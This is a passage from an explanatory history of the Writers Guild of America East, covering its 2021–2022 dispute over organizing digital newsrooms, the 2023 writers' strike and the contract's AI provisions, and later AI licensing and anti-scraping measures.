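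The financial claims were closer to the truth. All members paid a basic rate of dues, and those with large contracts also paid a percentage. Winship said that film and television writers supplied 75% of the Guild's revenue and broadcast news another 12%. That leaves 13% from digital members. Kyle told Flynn that the Guild spent $3 on organizing and serving digital members for every $1 they paid in dues. If both men were right, digital news took up roughly 39% of the budget.

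That is possible. Peterson (2022), in *Executive Director's Report to Council and Members*, put new organizing in all sectors at 10 to 15% of the budget, and about 8% in the latest year. Even if all of that had gone to digital newsrooms, negotiating and enforcing their contracts would have taken about a quarter of the budget, and about a quarter of the members worked under those contracts. Kyle's ratio therefore mostly reflects that journalists earn less than successful screenwriters and pay less in dues. It doesn't show that the Guild, which Peterson described as "fiscally sound," was in trouble.

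Some members also worried that lower-paid journalists would dilute the health and pension funds. Craig Mazin, a screenwriter in the Guild West, explained the problem in *Scriptnotes, Episode 514* (August and Mazin, 2021). Companies pay the health fund a percentage of each writer's earnings, up to a limit. Writers can qualify for insurance with earnings too low to cover its cost, so higher earners subsidize them. Adding a whole industry of lower-paid people would strain the fund.

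The reasoning is sound for anyone who joins that fund, but journalists did not enter it simply by joining the Guild. Their separate contracts could leave their health insurance with their employers, so the risk of dilution was probably small. At G/O Media, which had bought most of the old Gawker sites, the Guild bargained in 2022 to preserve the existing split of health costs.

A more serious danger was that screenwriters would leave the Guild East. Mazin said a member could transfer to the Guild West by sending a letter. The departing writers would still have worked under the MBA and kept their benefits, but the Guild East would have lost dues it could not easily replace. Mazin thought the threat was real, but he was uncomfortable hearing progressive writers talk about changing demographics as a reason to keep people out. He wanted the two guilds to merge and create divisions for different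 kinds of work. The Guild East eventually adopted something like the divisions he proposed.

### A divided result

The Guild announced the results on September 14. Winship won the presidency with 1,299 votes, and Cullen and Kyle won the other two offices. All three ran unopposed. Turnout was 30.09% of 6,746 eligible voters, or about 2,030 people, according to WGAE (2021). Roughly a third of those who voted did not vote for Winship.

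Solidarity did much better in the contested races. All seven of its Council candidates won, taking all three open staff seats and four of the eight open freelance seats, counting the two that Winship and Cullen had vacated. Gondelman received the most votes of any Council candidate, 1,130, and Simon kept his seat with 917. Because journalists could vote in the freelance races, the result does not measure what screenwriters alone wanted, but it meant that Winship could not settle the dispute on his ticket's terms.

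Winship was more conciliatory after the election. *High stakes union election is a big boost to labor organizing* (Flynn) reports that he called the campaign perhaps the hardest-fought in the Guild's history and asked the Council to find solutions in the interests of all members. Nolan wrote that "there are no enemies in a union."

### The settlement

A subcommittee was preparing options for restructuring the Guild by October, according to TheWrap's *After Contentious WGA East Election, What’s Next for the Newsroom Organizing Debate?*. In December the Council hired Susan Davis, a labor lawyer, and Susan Schurman, a professor at Rutgers University, to help it reach agreement. Council members broke into working groups and considered several plans, including a separate local, or branch with its own leaders, for digital members. They decided that a separate local would be too much for people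 with little experience of running a union, as Littleton (2022) reported in Variety's *WGA East Leaders Strike Compromise on Membership Battle*.

On February 16, 2022, the Council voted unanimously to resume digital organizing. Every Council member signed the letter in WGAE's *Writers Guild of America, East Resumes Organizing Digital Media* (2022), explaining that the union's makeup had changed over six years but its constitution had not. The Council then surveyed the membership. About 2,200 people answered, and fewer than half agreed that the Guild was changing for the better. Respondents' top priority was strong contracts.

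The Council unanimously proposed a new constitution on April 7. It replaced the freelance and staff categories with three work sectors: Film/TV/Streaming, Broadcast/Cable/Streaming News, and Online Media. Each would have its own vice president and a share of 20 Council seats in proportion to its membership, with at least two seats guaranteed. WGAE's *#NextChapter Resource Guide* set out who would decide what, including the terms of a separate resolution on organizing:

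| Decision | Who votes |
|---|---|
| President and secretary-treasurer | All members |
| A sector's vice president and Council seats | Members of that sector |
| MBA matters | Officers and Council members who work under the MBA |
| Contracts in the other sectors | Officers and Council members from the sector concerned |
| Trustees of the pension and health funds | Officers and Council members with past or present coverage under the funds |
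| Which workplaces to organize | A committee from all sectors, or the full Council if a third of the committee objects |

This met the screenwriters' main objection. Journalists could now become a majority without gaining control of the MBA, and even a journalist elected president would have no vote on it. In return, the Solidarity members got a commitment to organizing, including money for three more organizers and a promise not to abandon existing campaigns for the sake of balance.

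They also accepted that only one organizer would normally work on digital media and that the committee had to pursue growth in all sectors. By May the Council had approved a plan that favored online outlets that worked mainly in video and audio or belonged to companies that already had Guild contracts. Many of the early recruits had published mostly text, but an independent website that did so would no longer be an obvious target.

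Members approved the constitution by 1,567 votes to 40, or 98%, in a referendum that ended on June 9. Turnout was 24%, according to WGAE (2022). Winship said he was proud that the officers and Council had reached consensus on "what often seemed to be intractable issues."

Unnamed sources told Variety that Winship had led the effort to bridge the gap and keep the union from breaking up. David and Gail Lee, a Council member from broadcast news, praised the Council's work together in the Guild's announcement, WGAE's *#NextChapter* (2022), but neither singled him out. Winship credited Davis and Schurman, as well as Cullen and Kyle for working out the language. The anonymous praise is plausible, given that he presided over two unanimous votes by a Council on which his opponents had just won most of the open seats, though he had also helped create the division.

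The new system took effect in the September 2022 election. Film and television writers received twelve Council seats for 4,128 eligible voters, online media five for 1,682, and broadcast news three for 976 (WGAE, 2022). The two news sectors together made up about 39% of eligible voters. It is impossible to tell whether they would have reached half if the Guild had kept organizing online newsrooms, because it had organized no new ones in the year to May. Online members elected David as their vice president, and broadcast members chose Kathy McGee, who had run on Winship's ticket the year before. Turnout was below 15% in every sector.

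Digital organizing continued. Writers and editors at CBS News Digital later formed a 46-person unit, according to Labor Tribune's *CBS News Digital unionizes with Writers Guild of America East*. The Guild already represented their colleagues in CBS's television newsrooms, so they fit the new plan's recruiting priorities.

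## The 2023 strike, artificial intelligence and the handover

With the dispute over digital newsrooms largely settled, Winship spent the last months of his term dealing with a strike. Film and television writers walked out on May 2, 2023, mainly because streaming had changed how companies hired and paid them. Companies often hired a small group of writers for a few weeks to plan a series before deciding whether to make it. Residuals from a streaming series also stayed the same no matter how many people watched it.

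The WGA (2023), as the two guilds jointly call themselves, published a chart of the proposals as they stood on May 1. The guilds wanted each series to employ a minimum number of writers for a minimum number of weeks, and they wanted streaming residuals to rise with viewership. The studios rejected these proposals and made no counteroffer. The guilds estimated that, together, their proposals would bring writers about $429 million a year, compared with $86 million from the studios' offer.

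The AMPTP replied in *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023) that the staffing rule was a "hiring quota" and made no sense for shows with a single writer. It also valued its offer on minimum pay at $97 million a year, more than twice the guilds' figure of $41 million.

One row of the chart covered artificial intelligence. The guilds proposed barring AI from writing or rewriting "literary material," the MBA's term for the scripts, stories and other writing it covers. They also wanted to stop companies from using AI output as source material and from training AI on members' work. The studios rejected these proposals and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology.

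Writers had reason to distrust that offer, since in 2007 the AMPTP had wanted to study internet pay instead of granting it. John Lopez, a member of the WGA's AI working group, told Disconnect (2023) that the group thought the next negotiations, three years away, would be too late to raise AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only in November 2022. Lopez said that if it had come out even six months earlier, the studios would have had more time to establish their own practices before the guilds could bargain over them.

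The AMPTP pointed out that the existing MBA excluded any "corporate or impersonal purveyor" of writing from its definition of a writer, so AI could not receive a writing credit. But this did not settle pay, because a studio could deny the software a credit and still pay a human writer less for revising an AI draft.

### Winship on AI

In the first week of the strike, Winship told the Associated Press, "We're not totally against AI," and said it could be useful in some ways (Coyle, *ChatGPT is the ‘terrifying’ subtext of the writers’ strike*, 2023). But he thought too many people were using it against writers and "to create mediocrity," and he accused them of violating copyright and plagiarizing.

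Writers feared that a studio could have a chatbot produce a rough script, then hire a writer to fix it for the lower fee that the MBA sets for a rewrite. Winship spoke as if people were already using AI against writers, but there is little sign that the major studios were. The screenwriters Coyle interviewed mostly described what might happen. In 2025 the Guild West's magazine, Written By, reported that the guild had met with every major studio and had seen no evidence that they were generating scripts with AI or assigning writers to work on AI material. By then the contract that ended the strike had removed much of the reason to try, so the lack of evidence does not make the fear groundless.

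Mediocrity was a fair description of chatbots' writing in early 2023. The actors Alan Alda and Mike Farrell had just read a new *M\*A\*S\*H* scene written by ChatGPT, which Coyle judged not terrible but not very funny. Danny Strong, who created the series *Dopesick*, called ChatGPT a terrible writer but added that this could change. At the end of the year, Lopez argued that AI models tend toward the bland and average, and that he had theoretical reasons to expect slower progress than other people did.

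That prediction now looks wrong. In a 2025 experiment, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked readers to compare passages of up to 450 words in the styles of well-known authors, some by AI and some by graduates of creative writing programs, without telling them which was which. Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the researchers had only prompted the AI models. But after the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages for both style and quality. The experiment suggests that writers could not count on AI remaining mediocre, and that it mattered a great deal whose work companies could use to train it. It does not show that AI could replace a screenwriter, because a screenplay has to hold together for about a hundred pages.

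Winship was more certain about copyright than the courts have been. Much of the American litigation over AI training depends on fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled for the publisher Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, which had copied its legal summaries to train a competing research tool. That November, the Guild East joined a brief supporting the ruling. According to WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence*, the court decided that training AI on copyrighted material without consent is not fair use. Bibas's ruling was narrower, covering only AI that, like Ross's tool, does not generate text.

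Two rulings by federal judges in California in June 2025 support Winship on piracy but not on training in general. William Alsup found that the AI company Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, although he thought that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

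A further difficulty for screenwriters is that studios usually own the copyright in their scripts. In December 2024 the WGA wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney and Netflix, urging them to act against AI developers who had used members' work.

Plagiarism is a separate charge, since a program can imitate a writer's style without copying a line. As evidence, Lopez said that he and others had got an AI model to reproduce stage directions from the screenplay of *The Godfather*. This shows that models could copy text, but not that people usually used them that way.

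Some supporters of the strike thought the guilds were entirely wrong about AI. In Techdirt's *The Writers’ Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not*, a writer with screenwriting experience argued that ChatGPT could produce in three minutes the plots, character lists and treatments that normally took weeks. The writer compared the WGA to the British print unions that struck against desktop computers in 1986 and lost, and complained that screenwriters had a "superpower" their own union would not let them use.

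Lopez answered that writing is mostly thinking about what to say, not typing, and that he had found very limited uses for AI in his own work. He said the guild wanted to remove the financial incentive to adopt AI where it produced worse results.

The Techdirt writer had a point about the opening proposal, which, taken literally, would have stopped a writer from using AI to draft even one scene. But producing an outline faster helps a screenwriter only if the studio keeps paying the same for it, and the same writer conceded that the WGA might be right to fear more work for less pay. The final contract addressed both concerns by letting writers use AI with the company's consent and protecting their pay when they did.

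### The handover and the settlement

By August the two sides had moved closer on AI, but staffing was a harder problem. The WGA (2023) told members that the studios had shifted somewhat on AI but still refused to regulate the use of scripts for training. The AMPTP said during the strike that it had guaranteed that AI would not affect writers' pay, credit or separated rights (rights that the writer of an original story can keep after selling it, such as the right to publish it as a book). It said it had asked the guilds what was still missing and received no answer.

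That month Winship announced he would not run for another term. According to Next TV, he said he had decided this two years earlier, when he agreed to come back for one term, and called the timing during a strike "unfortunate." He also joked that some of his relatives had promised to hurt him if he ran again.

Lisa Takeuchi Cullen, his running mate in 2021 and by then vice president for film, television and streaming, ran unopposed to succeed Winship. The Guild announced her victory on September 21 in *2023 WGAE Council Elections Results* (2023). Only 13.3% of 7,166 eligible members voted for president, though many were on strike. Cullen was the first person of color and the third woman to lead the Guild, according to TheWrap's *WGA East Officially Elects Lisa Takeuchi Cullen as President*. She said a fair deal with the studios was "a when, not an if."

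Negotiators reached a tentative agreement three days later, on September 24, after five straight days of talks, according to Hey SoCal's *WGA members overwhelmingly ratify labor deal with studios*. Next TV had reported that Winship's term would end in September, but the Guild's election announcement didn't say when Cullen would take office, so it is unclear which of them was formally president at the time of the agreement. NPR (2023) was quoting Cullen as president by the time members ratified the contract, so Winship had led the Guild East through nearly all of the strike but not through the ratification.

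In 2008 Winship and Verrone had let members decide whether to end the strike. In 2023 the guilds' boards ended it themselves, effective September 27, so that writers could work while they voted on the contract, Fortune (2023) reported. The strike had lasted 148 days. Members approved the contract by 8,435 votes to 90, or 99%, according to WGA East's *WGA Ratifies 2023 Tentative Agreement with AMPTP* (2023). More than twice as many people voted as in 2008.

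Most minimum payments rose by 5%, then 4%, then 3.5% over the contract, according to WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA*. The compounded increase was about 13%, roughly halfway between the 16.9% the guilds had asked for and the 9.3% the studios had offered. Writers also won a bonus for streaming programs with large audiences, an idea the studios had rejected in May.

### The AI terms of the 2023 contract

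The AI terms form Article 72 of the MBA, which the WGA (2023) published in full. The article defines generative AI broadly, as software that finds patterns in data and uses them to produce text or other content.

Under the opening provision of Article 72, AI cannot be a "writer" because it is not a person, and nothing it produces counts as literary material. Lopez said the guilds had to fight a long time for this, although the AMPTP had maintained in May that the old contract already excluded nonhuman writers. The provision does not stop a studio from generating a script with AI, but that script has no standing of its own under the MBA.

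Source material, such as a novel or magazine article that a writer adapts, can affect the writer's credit and separated rights, and drafts or notes that a company assigns to a writer can lower the fee. Under Article 72, AI text can have neither effect. This protection applies only to AI text that nobody has yet published or exploited, so the companies also promised not to publish such text in order to avoid the rule.

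A writer may use AI if the company consents and the writer follows its policies. The result still counts as the writer's own literary material. The company can refuse, for instance because AI text might weaken its copyright in the script. It cannot require a writer to write with ChatGPT or a similar program, but it can require the use of software that checks for plagiarism.

A company must also disclose when it gives a writer AI-generated material. This is probably the hardest clause to enforce, because the writer may have no other way to know.

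The guilds won no restriction on the use of scripts to train AI. Both sides reserved their legal rights, so writers and the WGA can still argue later that training AI on their scripts is unlawful. Coyle (2023) noted in *Hollywood screenwriters’ deal hints at future labor battles* that nothing in the contract prohibits studios from training AI on scripts they own. The companies did agree to meet the guild at least twice a year, if it asked, to discuss how they were using AI.

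In the contract's example of how the pay rules work, a studio generates a complete screenplay with AI and hires a writer to revise it. The studio must pay at least the full minimum for a screenplay, plus an additional amount that the MBA requires when a writer receives no assigned material. Without Article 72, it could try to treat the job as a rewrite. The AI draft does not count in deciding the writer's credit, and the writer remains eligible for separated rights. If the studio then hires a second writer to revise the first writer's version, it can pay the second writer the ordinary rewrite minimum, and the first writer's script counts in deciding the credit.

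The studio therefore saves nothing on the first writer's minimum by starting with AI. But established writers usually earn more than the minimum, and Article 72 does not stop a company from offering them less than before or ordering fewer drafts. Media executive Barry Diller told CNBC that the guilds had ended up with a paragraph that "protected nothing from no one." He was wrong about pay and credit but nearly right about AI training.

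### The protections since 2023

Article 72 covers only work under the MBA, so it did not apply to the journalists whose place in the union had prompted Winship's return as president. WGA East has since negotiated AI protections in several of their contracts, and its Council created an AI task force with members from film and television, broadcast news and online media.

The lack of limits on AI training became more pressing in December 2025, when Disney announced a three-year deal to license hundreds of its characters to OpenAI for Sora, a video generator. In a letter to members, the guilds accused OpenAI and other companies of stealing vast libraries of work (WGA East, *WGA on Disney-Sora Licensing Deal*, 2025).

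The WGA (2026) and the studios concluded the next MBA in April 2026. It keeps the 2023 protections and adds a rule on licensing. If a company sells an unaffiliated business the right to train a commercial, public-facing AI system on MBA-covered writing, it must notify the guild in writing. The guild can then ask for a meeting about the license, including any payment to writers. According to the WGA's summary, the rule covers finished films and programs as well as scripts, though the clause itself mentions only literary material.

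This gives writers information they might not otherwise have had, but not a veto or a guaranteed share of the money. It also excludes training by a studio or its affiliates, and it might not apply to a deal like Disney's if the license covered characters but no writing.

Members ratified the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38%, according to WGA East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). Its main achievement was a projected $280 million in new company contributions to the writers' health fund, where in-network costs had risen 13% a year since 2019. That was a sensible priority, but the contract lasts until May 1, 2030, a year longer than usual. In 2023, Lopez had thought three years was too long to wait for AI rules, and by the same reasoning, accepting four years without limits on AI training was a considerable risk.

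Tom Fontana, the creator of the HBO prison drama *Oz*, was by then president of the Guild East. In October 2026 the Guild announced a partnership with Cloak, whose software scrambles a document so that people can read it but most AI models cannot. Phillips reports in *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company* that members get it free and nonmembers can add it for $10 when they register a script with the Guild. Fontana said that members would no longer need to worry that a script they sent to a producer or agent would train an AI model, or that the recipient would read only an AI-generated summary. That is too confident, because Cloak claims to defeat only most AI models, and anyone who can read a script can retype it. The software also cannot protect scripts that AI companies have already used.
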